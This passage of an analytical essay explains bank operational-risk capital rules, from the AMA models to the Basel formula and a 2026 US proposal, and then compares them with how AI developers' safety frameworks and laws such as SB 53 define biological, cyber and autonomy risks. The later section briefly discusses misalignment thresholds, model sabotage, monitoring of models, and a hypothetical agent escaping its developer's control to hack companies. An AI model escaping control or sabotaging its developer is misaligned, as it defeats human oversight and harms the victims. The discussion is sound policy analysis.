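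In 2015 Bill Coen, the Committee's secretary general, told Risk.net that the AMA "has not worked as intended" and that he expected the Committee to propose removing it. Many operational-risk specialists had expected the Committee to reform it instead. The Committee was also restricting banks' models for other risks. Risk.net's *Reining in capital models is bad for risk management* describes proposals to limit how much the results of banks' models could vary and to make every bank calculate market risk by a standard method as well.

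Peters, Shevchenko, Hassani and Chapelle published the most detailed defence of the AMA in 2016. They accepted that AMA results were hard to compare, but thought the remedy was to standardise the models. They objected that using a single formula means assuming that all banks' losses follow one pattern, although banks differ in size, business and country. They also noted that the Committee had not recalibrated the simple methods since 2004, and argued that every such rule should come with a plan for revising it. Many practitioners and academics in Australia, Europe and the United States supported their views.

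*Adios AMA* reported that banks also worried that abolishing the AMA would discourage investment in modelling and make the world riskier. Practitioners had an interest in keeping the models, but Risk.net wrote that supervisors agreed with the industry that collecting loss data and modelling risks had improved risk management. This agreement deserves some weight, though it does not show that losses fell. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision found in 2008 that banks had made considerable progress in collecting and using loss data since its previous exercise in 2002.

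In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed replacing banks' own models with a standard formula. Banks would still have to collect data on their losses, which the formula would combine with figures from their financial statements. The Committee argued that this approach would be as simple and comparable as a standardised method while keeping the AMA's sensitivity to risk. Peters and colleagues disputed that. Even so, a bank can learn from its loss records and scenario workshops without using them to set its own minimum capital.

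Standardising the models could have made them far more comparable. If the Committee had prescribed the cells, the severity curves and the dependence between cells, banks would have had much less room to choose a low figure. But they would still have had to estimate the tail from very few losses, and nobody could have tested the result within a decade. The Committee would also have had to defend the curves it chose for thousands of different businesses.

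However, the Committee never tried a mandatory standard model. Its guidelines left national supervisors free to follow their own approaches, and it still saw a wide range of practices in 2016. This shows that encouragement had not been enough, but not that a mandatory model would have failed.

### Models under Pillar 2

The Committee's decision concerned Pillar 1, the part of the Basel framework that sets minimum requirements for all banks. Under Pillar 2, each bank assesses how much capital it needs, and its supervisor reviews that assessment and can require more than the minimum. Banks could still use models for their Pillar 2 assessments.

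Many large banks adapted their AMA models to help calculate Pillar 2 estimates, according to Risk.net's *Basel op risk modelling blow shifts focus to Pillar 2*. One reason is that a formula based on financial statements and past losses cannot reflect a danger that has affected neither. If a bank moves its payments to a new computer system, for example, scenario analysis can account for a failure of that system before one happens. Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reported that banks would keep the models and reassign the people who had built them to measuring such forward-looking risks.

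Under Pillar 2, a supervisor could treat the model's figure as one piece of evidence, ask what had produced it and require extra capital for a weakness that the model missed. The estimates were no more accurate, because correlation, external losses and scenarios were still difficult to handle. A bank still had a reason to prefer a low figure if the supervisor was likely to base the extra requirement on it, but a low figure could no longer reduce the Pillar 1 minimum.

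## The standard formula that replaced the models, and how it performs

The Pillar 1 minimum for operational risk now comes from a formula. A bank needs its accounts and, in some countries, ten years of loss records to use it, but no severity curves, scenarios or estimates of dependence. The 2017 formula is

capital = BIC × ILM

The business indicator component (BIC) rises with the amount of business the bank does, and the internal loss multiplier (ILM) adjusts it up or down for the bank's past losses. The multiplier adds together losses from fraud, lawsuits and floods, so €50 million lost to card thieves has the same effect as €50 million lost in court.

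### The business indicator

The business indicator (BI) has three parts, each averaged over three years. The interest, leases and dividends part is net interest income, capped at 2.25% of interest-earning assets, plus dividends received. The services part is the larger of fee income and fee expenses, plus the larger of other operating income and other operating expenses. The financial part adds the net results on the trading book and the banking book (roughly, assets the bank trades and assets it keeps), counting a loss on either as a positive number.

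Here is the calculation for an invented bank.

| Part of the BI | The bank's figures, € billion (illustrative) | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, leases and dividends | Net interest income 6.0, limited to 2.25% of 240; dividends 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Services | Fee income 3.2, fee expenses 1.0; other operating income 0.2, other operating expenses 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Financial | Trading-book loss 0.7; banking-book profit 0.2 | 0.9 |
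| BI | | 10.0 |

This fixes some faults of gross income, the measure used in Basel II's simple methods. A trading loss could reduce the requirement under those methods, but here the €0.7 billion loss increases it. The 2.25% limit helps lenders with high margins, such as credit card companies, whose interest rates are high mostly because many of their borrowers default. But a trading desk that handles enormous volumes and breaks even still adds nothing to the financial part, although a desk that size gives a rogue trader plenty of opportunity.

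To get from the BI to the BIC, the bank applies coefficients that work like income tax bands: 12% on the first €1 billion, 15% on the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% on anything above that. For the invented bank,

BIC = 0.12 × €1 billion + 0.15 × €9 billion = €1.47 billion

The rising coefficients reflect an assumption that operational risk grows faster than business volume. As a result, a merger can raise the capital requirement. In an illustrative case, two banks with a BI of €20 billion each have a BIC of €2.97 billion each, or €5.94 billion together. If they merge, the BIC rises to €6.27 billion, even if the two businesses run exactly as before. AMA banks had claimed a diversification benefit for having many different risks, but the formula requires them to hold proportionally more capital because they are large. Peters and colleagues objected to the same feature in the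 2016 proposal, where the coefficients rose more steeply.

### The internal loss multiplier

The second half of the formula starts from the loss component, LC, which is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the previous ten years. The multiplier compares it with the BIC:

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If LC equals the BIC, the expression in brackets is e and its logarithm is 1, so past losses make no difference. For the invented bank, this happens when losses average €98 million a year.

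| Average annual losses, € million (illustrative) | LC, € billion | ILM | Capital, € billion | Added to risk-weighted assets, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.23 | 15.3 |
| 98 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 1.47 | 18.4 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 1.84 | 23.0 |
| 500 | 7.50 | 1.69 | 2.48 | 31.0 |

A bank that loses €200 million a year needs only 50% more capital than one that loses €50 million, because the logarithm and the power of 0.8 both dampen the effect of losses. The multiplier cannot fall below 0.54, so even a bank with no losses must hold capital equal to more than half its BIC.

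The number 15 replaces the severity curves used in the AMA. It represents the ratio between losses in a very bad year and an average one, and it is the same for every bank. In simulations by Peters and colleagues, one bank's 99.9% value-at-risk was 13.5 times its average annual losses. When they made the tail heavier, the ratio rose to 30. A fixed 15 is therefore about right for the first simulated bank but only half the ratio for the second, and the formula provides no way to tell which kind a real bank is.

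Banks count losses of €20,000 or more, and a bank without ten years of good records can start with five years. The multiplier is normally 1 for a bank with a BI of €1 billion or less. A supervisor can let a bank exclude losses that are no longer relevant, for instance because the bank has sold the business that caused them. This partly addresses the old complaint that capital requirements under AMA models continued to reflect activities banks had abandoned.

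The multiplier also gives a bank a reason to prevent losses. If the invented bank normally loses €50 million a year, an extra €10 million loss raises its requirement by about €6 million for ten years. The bank has the same reason to argue that an event was not an operational loss.

### Where past losses count

The Basel Committee lets national authorities set the ILM to 1 for every bank. The two banks with average losses of €50 million and €200 million would then both need €1.47 billion of capital. That is €0.24 billion more than under the full formula for the first bank and €0.37 billion less for the second.

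The European Union set the multiplier to 1 in its third Capital Requirements Regulation, which has applied since January 2025. It said it wanted to simplify the calculation and treat banks alike across member states. Australia's regulator also set the multiplier to 1, as did Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority in rules due to take effect in January 2027. Canada and Japan kept a multiplier based on losses.

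So a formula meant to make banks comparable gives different results in different countries. Under the international formula, the bank with average losses of €200 million would need 25% more capital where past losses count than where they don't. Anyone comparing banks in different countries has to know whether past losses count for each one. But that is a single published choice, whereas comparing two AMA banks meant understanding both models.

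Even with the ILM at 1, a bank's losses have a small effect on its capital requirement, because operational losses count among other operating expenses in the services part of the BI. Suppose the hypothetical bank pays €1 billion to settle a lawsuit. Its other operating expenses already exceed its other operating income, so the three-year average of the BI rises by €333 million, and the capital requirement rises by 15% of that amount, or €50 million. A bank whose other operating income was much larger than its other operating expenses might see no increase.

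Even with the multiplier set to 1, EU banks with a BI of €750 million or more must still record their operational losses. Under the Basel Committee's disclosure rules, banks with a BI above €1 billion should publish ten years of annual loss totals. Supervisors can use those records when they set extra requirements under Pillar 2.

### The US proposal of March 2026

In the United States, where the largest banks had no alternative to the AMA, the models are still in the rules. Neither a 2023 proposal to replace them nor a milder 2024 version became law. The 2023 proposal included a loss multiplier with a floor of 1, so a bank's loss history could raise its capital requirement but not lower it. Regulators estimated that the whole package would increase requirements for common equity (mainly ordinary shares and retained profits) by 16% at the affected bank holding companies. The 2024 version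 would have meant a 9% increase for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), dropped the 2023 plan and issued a new one. They published it in the Federal Register on 27 March as *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). The plan would bind nine banking groups, eight of them global systemically important banks, and others could opt in.

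The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that these banks' operational risk-weighted assets would be 12.5 times the BIC. There would be no ILM. The BI would have two components instead of three and would still use a three-year average, according to *Capital Recalibration*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen.

Regulators argue first that the new rule would be simpler. The largest US banks now calculate their capital ratios in two ways and have to satisfy both, and the rule would leave one. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), staff describe an explicit requirement, based on income and expenses, that would capture risk across the broad range of US banks' activities, including some that the other capital rules barely cover. *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*, in the trade publication National Mortgage News, quotes the regulators'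 example of fee-based businesses, which can produce operational losses without creating much credit or market risk.

Yet the proposal would also require less capital for some fee-based businesses than the international formula does. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), an official fact sheet, justifies this by citing the lower operational risk observed in investment management, investment services and treasury services other than lending. EY's *US Basel III Proposal* (2026), a consultancy's guide, adds that banks could subtract more of their expenses from non-interest income. If the invented bank could deduct all its fee expenses from its fee income, its BI would fall by €1 billion and its required capital by €150 million (illustrative). *Basel III*, by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, describes the proposed indicator as more flexible than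 the EU and UK versions.

These adjustments bring back something like Basel II's weights for different business lines, but sometimes rank the lines differently. EY list global payments among the businesses that would benefit because of their historically low losses. Basel II had given payment and settlement its highest weight, 18%, and Moscadelli's estimates from 2002 data put that business line among those with the heaviest tails. The newer judgement rests on more years of data, but a business with low average losses can still have a heavy tail, which is much harder to observe.

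EY also report that past losses would enter the calculation as a three-year average added inside the BIC, instead of through a multiplier based on ten years of losses. If the average is added to the BI before the coefficients apply, a $1 billion loss would raise the requirement of a bank in the 15% band by $50 million for three years (illustrative). Under the full international formula, the same loss would raise the invented bank's requirement by about €450 million for ten years, if its losses had previously averaged €50 million.

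### Lower than the models, higher than the current minimum

Whether the US proposal raises or lowers the charge for operational risk depends on the baseline. EY reports the regulators' estimate that operational risk-weighted assets would be 46.9% lower than under the banks' models. The regulators also estimated that the requirement for operational risk would rise by about 14.9%, according to a June 2026 comment letter from the Bank Policy Institute (2026), which represents large banks, and four other business associations.

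Both estimates can be right. The largest banks calculate two capital ratios today, and only one includes a modelled charge for operational risk. The other is usually stricter, so even a large modelled charge seldom determines how much capital a bank needs. Operational risk affects the stricter ratio only through the Federal Reserve's stress test, which projects each bank's losses, including operational losses, in a hypothetical severe recession. The Federal Reserve uses the result to set an extra buffer of at least 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The 14.9% figure is the increase from current requirements to those under the new charge and a revised stress test combined.

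This risks counting operational losses twice, once in the formula and again in the buffer. The two also overlap because the buffer is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which the formula increases. For a US bank with the invented bank's figures in dollars, the formula would add $18.4 billion to risk-weighted assets, and a 2.5% buffer on that amount would be another $0.46 billion of capital (illustrative).

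Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor who had earlier worried about the overlap, told the March meeting that changes to the stress test would largely neutralise it. The associations disagree, citing the estimated 14.9% increase. That estimate assumed the stress-test changes as first proposed. The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted a final version on 30 September, so the increase could now be somewhat different.

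Operational risk is a small part of the package, which would cut common equity requirements for the largest banks by 2.4%, or by 4.8% with the stress-test changes. Federal Reserve staff said the lower requirements could make bank failures more likely, but by an immaterial amount.

The rule was not final in early December 2026. According to EconoTimes, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December that the Fed expected to finish it shortly, but she gave no date. The associations want compliance to be mandatory no earlier than January 2028.

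### How much one loss moves the requirement

Peters and colleagues tested the 2016 proposal by simulating 1,000 years of losses for banks of three sizes. They held the BI at €2 billion and kept the underlying risk constant, so a bank's requirement could change only by chance. It could still more than double from one year to the next. Two banks with identical risks could therefore have requirements that differed by a factor of more than two, the sort of result that had discredited the AMA.

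The 2016 proposal gave extra weight to very large losses. Its loss component was the sum of seven times average annual losses, seven times the annual average from losses above €10 million, and five times the annual average from losses above €100 million. A euro lost in a €1 billion settlement therefore counted 19 times, while a euro lost in a small theft counted seven times. In the 2017 formula, every euro counts 15 times. The Committee also added the power of 0.8, reduced the number of size bands from five to three, and cut the top coefficient from 29% to 18%.

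The table compares the two versions for a bank that has had only losses of €10 million or less and then suffers one of €1 billion.

| Bank (illustrative) | 2016 proposal, € billion | 2017 formula, € billion |
|---|---|---|
| BI of €10 billion, losses averaging €50 million | 1.17 → 1.91 (up 63%) | 1.23 → 1.67 (up 37%) |
| BI of €2 billion, losses averaging €20 million | 0.23 → 0.45 (up 93%) | 0.28 → 0.50 (up 78%) |

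The final version is clearly steadier than the draft at the larger bank but only slightly steadier at the smaller one, where a €1 billion loss is so large relative to the bank's business that the dampening has little effect. After ten years the loss drops out of the average and the requirement falls again, even if nothing has changed at the bank. Peters and colleagues' "more than double" finding comes from simulations of the draft, not the 2017 formula, but the problem they identified remains in a milder form.

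Where the ILM is 1, nearly all of this instability disappears. At the larger bank, the same €1 billion loss raises capital by at most €50 million, through the BI. In the earlier lognormal example, where the bank had data on only 50 other losses, a loss of that size roughly tripled the modelled capital.

### Do past losses predict future ones?

Removing past losses from the formula would discard information about future ones. *The Information Value of Past Losses in Operational Risk*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Curti and Migueis (2023), found that past operational losses at US banks helped to predict future losses even after controlling for a wide range of financial characteristics. The paper suggests that this is because losses reflect things that are hard to measure directly, such as the quality of a bank's controls, its risk culture and its appetite for risk.

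This is a problem for the countries that set the ILM to 1, because two banks with the same accounts will have the same requirement even if their loss records are very different and their prospects probably differ too. Big banks lose more than small ones every year, so past losses would help predict future losses even if they reflected only size, which the BI already accounts for. Curti and Migueis found that past losses add information beyond a bank's financial characteristics.

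The ILM may still not use that information well. Past losses could help predict next year's losses without justifying a multiplier of 15, a power of 0.8 or a logarithm. The capital is meant to cover a one-in-1,000 year, and being able to predict losses in an ordinary year doesn't mean being able to predict them in such an extreme one.

Curti and Migueis found that the number of past losses generally predicts future losses better than their size does, according to the Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026), a letter to the US regulators. This is probably because the number is more stable. A bank with weak controls may have hundreds of small losses every year, while a single huge loss may or may not fall within the last ten years.

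The ILM uses the total cost of a bank's losses, not their number, and one or two events can make up most of that total. As a hypothetical example, a bank with 1,000 losses of €500,000 over ten years and a bank with a single loss of €500 million have the same average, €50 million a year, and so the same multiplier. On this evidence, the first bank may be the one to worry about. The Committee's decision to drop the extra weight on large losses looks sensible in that light, and a multiplier that took some account of the number of losses might have been steadier and more informative. But small losses are the easiest to hide or merge with others, and a bank would have a reason to do so if each one raised its capital requirement.

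### The banks' comparison with 2008

The industry associations tried to check the total amount of capital directly by comparing the US proposal's requirement with the worst year of losses in the records of ORX, the banks' loss-data consortium. In that year, 2008, eight of the nine affected banking groups had operational losses equal to 15.5% of revenue. The proposal would require capital equal to 20.9% of revenue, with 15.9 points from the formula and 5.0 from the stress test. The total would be about a third larger than the 2008 losses, and the formula alone would roughly match them.

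The associations argue that the true margin is wider. ORX dates a loss by when the underlying event happened, not when the bank paid. Years of settlements over mortgages sold before the crisis therefore count as losses in 2008, although banks had until well into the next decade to absorb them. The associations say this biases the 15.5% upward, and they are right that no bank had to pay all that money in one year.

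They argue for a change that would benefit their members. In their letter, they ask regulators to replace the coefficients of 12%, 15% and 18% with a uniform 12%, which would cut operational risk-weighted assets at the eight largest banks by $272 billion. At a capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, that is about $22 billion of capital. They also ask regulators to consider a coefficient below 12%. For the invented bank with a BI of €10 billion, a flat 12% would reduce the requirement by 18%, from €1.47 billion to €1.2 billion.

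The arithmetic is useful, but it cannot show that the requirement is too high. ORX's records go back only to the early 2000s, and a one-in-1,000 year would be worse than the worst of the about 20 years they cover. If the aim is still close to the AMA's 99.9% standard, a requirement one-third above the 2008 losses is not obviously too high.

The combined total can also hide a shortfall at one bank, which cannot use another bank's capital. In an illustrative case, eight banks have equal revenue, and one has losses of 80% of its revenue while the other seven have losses of just over 6% each. Total losses are still 15.5% of revenue, below the 20.9% requirement, but the first bank's losses are almost four times its own requirement. The associations' figures don't show how unevenly the losses of 2008 fell. Berger and colleagues found that the largest 1% of losses made up about 85% of the money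 lost in an average quarter, which suggests that the distribution was far from even.

Banks were also losing money on loans and securities in 2008, and the same capital had to cover those losses as well as the operational ones. The comparison still makes it hard to argue that the formula requires a trivial amount of capital for the industry as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the formula gives each bank the right share.

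### Stability and comparability against sensitivity

A good capital requirement would rise when a bank becomes riskier, not when it is merely unlucky. For heavy-tailed risks, the 2017 formula does roughly the opposite. When Peters and colleagues raised σ from 2.5 to 2.8 for a simulated bank, its value-at-risk nearly tripled, although its average annual loss grew by only a third. As an illustration, suppose that this bank has a BI of €10 billion and that its ten-year loss records show the same increase in average loss. The 2017 formula would raise its capital from €1.62 billion to €1.78 billion, or less than 10%. With the ILM set at 1, the increase would be nearly zero.

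An AMA model might not have detected the change either, because the bank has only ten heavy-tailed losses a year, too few to tell 2.5 from 2.8 with any confidence. A single loss above €1 billion would be some evidence, since such losses would occur about once in 410 years at 2.5 and once in 110 years at 2.8. But most banks would go a decade without one at either value. The formula gives up sensitivity to such changes, which the models had in theory but often lacked in practice.

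The formula improves on the models most clearly in comparability. Outsiders could not tell how much of the variation in AMA banks' capital came from risk and how much from modelling choices. Under the formula, the requirements of two banks with the same BI differ, if at all, only because of one number that anyone can recalculate from published losses. The requirement may be wrong for both banks, but neither can lower it by choosing a different severity curve. A bank can still restructure its income or dispute what counts as a loss. The associations' letter, for example, asks US regulators not to treat corrections to a bank's accounts as operational loss events.

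The Risk Accounting Standards Board suggests a way to recover some sensitivity to risk without returning to the models. It supports removing banks' own models from the minimum requirement, but objects that business volume is only a proxy for risk. In its example, two payment platforms have similar income. One runs on ageing systems with unresolved audit findings and manual reconciliation, while the other has recently tested its controls and fixes problems promptly. An income-based formula would treat the two alike until the first suffered losses.

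They propose that regulators collect a few standard indicators, such as overdue audit findings, control test results, near misses and dependence on particular suppliers, and check whether these predict losses better than size and past losses do. Barings's auditors, for example, had reported a weakness of this kind months before the bank failed. The indicators would not affect capital, at least at first. The organisation develops methods for measuring operational risk, so it would benefit from the idea, but it is asking only for a trial. Using the indicators to set capital requirements after a successful trial would be harder, because a bank's managers would then have a reason to close overdue audit findings quickly, whether or not they had fixed the problems.

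## How AI laws and developers define biological, cyber and autonomy risks

Bank capital rules express risk as an amount of money, while AI developers and lawmakers start from a list of dangers and define when each is serious enough to act on. The main AI frameworks and laws do not combine biological, cyber and autonomy risk into one number. A few require an overall judgement, which the developer can give in words.

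### One threshold for each danger

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and describes what the company will do once a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, lists twelve such frameworks.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. The table lists them alongside the ratings from Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), when some thresholds were worded slightly differently.

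| Danger | A model meets the threshold if it could | Risk in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Very low but not negligible |
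| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Very low |

Each threshold calls for different precautions. For known weapons, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous answers, checks on users who are exempt from the filters, and protection against theft of the model. For misalignment, it promises to describe its models' behaviour and its monitoring in regular risk reports. For automated research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The policy also recommends stricter precautions for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

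The thresholds require judgement, even where they contain numbers. "Double the pace" means as much progress in one year as in two ordinary years. If an ordinary year multiplies effective computing power by nine, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. Anthropic reworded this threshold in April and again in July 2026, conceding that it had been hard to apply. In November, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build, and said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold.

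OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each category has two thresholds, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability also requires them during development. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical capability when it published this version.

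OpenAI has no such thresholds for autonomy risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy and self-replication as "Research Categories", which the company studies but which do not yet qualify for tracking. OpenAI does require safeguards against misaligned models, but only a model's cyber capability triggers them. This makes some sense, because a model that is good at hacking is better able to escape from its developer. One test result can therefore lead to precautions against two different dangers.

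Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. It takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches a level, the framework calls for tighter security and a written case that release is safe. The company judges whether the risk is acceptable, but the framework has no formula for weighing one danger against another.

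Under frameworks like these, a single danger can hold up a release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI did not need to work out how dangerous Astra was in biology. Separate thresholds also prevent a reassuring result in biology from offsetting a worrying one in cyber. A combined figure could have allowed that, much as Basel II let losses in one business line reduce a bank's capital requirement for the others.

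### Overall judgements in words

Early frameworks gave models an overall grade. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o rated the model as medium risk overall, with persuasion borderline medium and the other three categories low. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, assigned each model an "AI Safety Level", and either dangerous misuse or early signs of autonomy could raise that level.

In effect, both companies used the highest category as the grade for the whole model. This avoids having to convert the dangers into a common unit, though "medium" must still mean something similar in each category. But a model with medium risk in every category gets the same grade as a model with medium risk in just one, so the grade does not measure total risk.

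Anthropic's current policy requires an overall risk assessment and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. The company's website says its risk reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the February report stated its conclusions in words. It concluded that risk was low for each of the four dangers, with a caveat about faster AI progress, and that continuing to develop AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

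Rating each risk "low" is a weaker claim than rating the total "low", and it can stay true while the total rises. By August, Anthropic had raised its misalignment rating from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic also rated automated research low, with less confidence than before, and again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test. Any sum of the four risks would presumably have risen between the two reports, but the verbal ratings don't show by how much.

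Anthropic uses something like a sum to decide which dangers to concentrate on. The February report describes "expected" damages, the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, added up over all possible harms. The company sometimes estimates these roughly and sometimes just reasons about which dangers are likely to score highest. Expected damages are similar to a bank's average annual loss, but Anthropic uses them to rank dangers and does not set a limit on the total.

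Anthropic's August report applies similar reasoning within a single category. As Mowshowitz describes it, the report defines misalignment risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after precautions. It divides that risk into parts, each with a probability, a size and a fraction that the precautions fail to prevent. He accepts the definition but doesn't know how anyone would calculate the result. Banks use similar main inputs, frequency and severity, but they also have a database of past losses. Anthropic's definition helps to organise an argument, but the report still rates the risk as "low" rather than giving a figure.

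### Deaths or dollars

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, developers' frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This explains why the laws list similar dangers. The two state laws also define how much harm counts as catastrophic.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

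- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar threshold for "critical harm" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Later amendments replaced much of the bill with wording modelled on California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

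These tests set the same trigger for very different events. A pandemic might meet it through deaths and a cyberattack through damage, and the developer would have the same duties to assess and manage the risk in either case. The table shows what it would imply to treat the two halves of each test as equivalent, so that 50 people are worth $1 billion. It includes OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

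| Definition | People | Damage | Implied value per person (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE bill as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $100 million, taking 2,000 people and $200 billion |

The casualty and dollar figures make more sense as two separate thresholds, each set where harm seemed serious enough, than as a price on life. Read as a price, they would imply that New York's legislators valued a life at half as much as California's did, and that OpenAI values it at five times as much, which is hard to believe. The laws also count a serious injury the same as a death, which would be a strange choice for anyone trying to price harm.

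California's test also does not add deaths and damage together. A hypothetical incident that kills 45 people and does $900 million of damage meets neither threshold, although at $20 million per person the combined harm would total $1.8 billion. Ten unrelated incidents that each do $200 million of damage also fall outside the definition, because the harm must come from a single incident. Above the threshold, the law treats 51 deaths the same as five million.

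Different kinds of harm can in principle be converted into money. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, which includes a dollar value for illness and deaths. But a legislature does not need a conversion rate to decide which risks a developer must assess, and setting one would start an argument about the value of life.

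SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for harm than Anthropic's voluntary policy, which is about existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it deals with legal definitions in separate documents, so it has several lists of dangers. The voluntary policy has no threshold for cyber risk, but the compliance framework Anthropic published for SB 53 covers cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, according to a company post. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, has four categories, including biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Anyone adding up a developer's risks would first have to choose which list to use.

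### The EU's test of overall risk

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a combined assessment. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. In a framework reproduced by METR (2025), one developer uses the same four categories and promises a method for deciding when a risk becomes unacceptable.

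For each risk, the developer sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. If tiers are unsuitable, the developer can use other criteria. The developer must then decide, allowing for a safety margin, whether each risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable.

The code treats total risk as important but does not prescribe a method for judging whether it is acceptable, much as the Basel Committee left AMA banks to choose their own models. A developer could add up its estimates, or it could argue that the overall risk is acceptable because each separate risk is. The second approach works only if each risk is far enough below the acceptable limit. For illustration, if four independent risks each had a chance of just under one in 1,000 a year, and one in 1,000 was the most that anyone would accept, the chance of at least one catastrophe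 in a year would be about one in 250.

### Reasons for keeping the categories apart

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped assigning safety levels to whole models. It wrote that the change allowed "more targeted application of safeguards based on specific capabilities". A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does little to stop a model from sabotaging its developer's code, and the company could not tell from an overall score which precaution to strengthen. In March 2025 it added that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be close to a dangerous level of capability in one field but not in another.

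Another reason, according to the February report, is that studying a few dangers closely is more likely to produce robust safeguards than spreading the same effort over many. Anthropic chooses dangers that are highly likely, could do great damage and in which AI plays a clear part. It also favours those that are hard to detect early. The report notes that defences against biological attack are harder to build than defences against cyberattack, which helps explain why the company's policy has two thresholds for biology and none for cyber. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but still finds the omission odd.

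OpenAI's reasons for not tracking autonomy have more to do with measurement. It tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Autonomy did not meet all five criteria in 2025. A total of only the tracked categories would therefore omit autonomy, except for the part covered under AI self-improvement.

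These are good reasons to have separate thresholds, but weaker reasons not to estimate a total as well. A bank could set separate limits on fraud and system failures and still add up its losses. The reasons do mean, however, that the categories were designed to trigger precautions, and nobody checked whether adding them up would make sense.

### The AI categories beside the bank grid

AI categories mostly sort dangers by what a model can do, or by who or what is in control at the time, whereas the 56-cell Basel grid sorted losses by event type and business line. The difference becomes clear when one incident involves several AI categories.

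Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and, with nobody directing it, breaks into companies' computers and causes $2 billion in damage. Here is how each scheme would probably classify it.

| Scheme | Category |
|---|---|
| Basel grid, for a bank among the victims | External fraud, in the business line that lost money |
| SB 53 | Both an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of control |
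| OpenAI's framework | Cybersecurity, with autonomy as a research category |
| Anthropic's policy | Misalignment, but only if the attack makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |

Now suppose that a criminal gang directs the same attack from start to finish. The bank would classify the loss as before. Under SB 53, however, the incident no longer fits the listed cyberattack category, because humans are supervising it, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. OpenAI would still count it as a cyber risk. The damage is the same, but how the AI schemes classify it depends on how much the humans were involved, which investigators might take months to establish.

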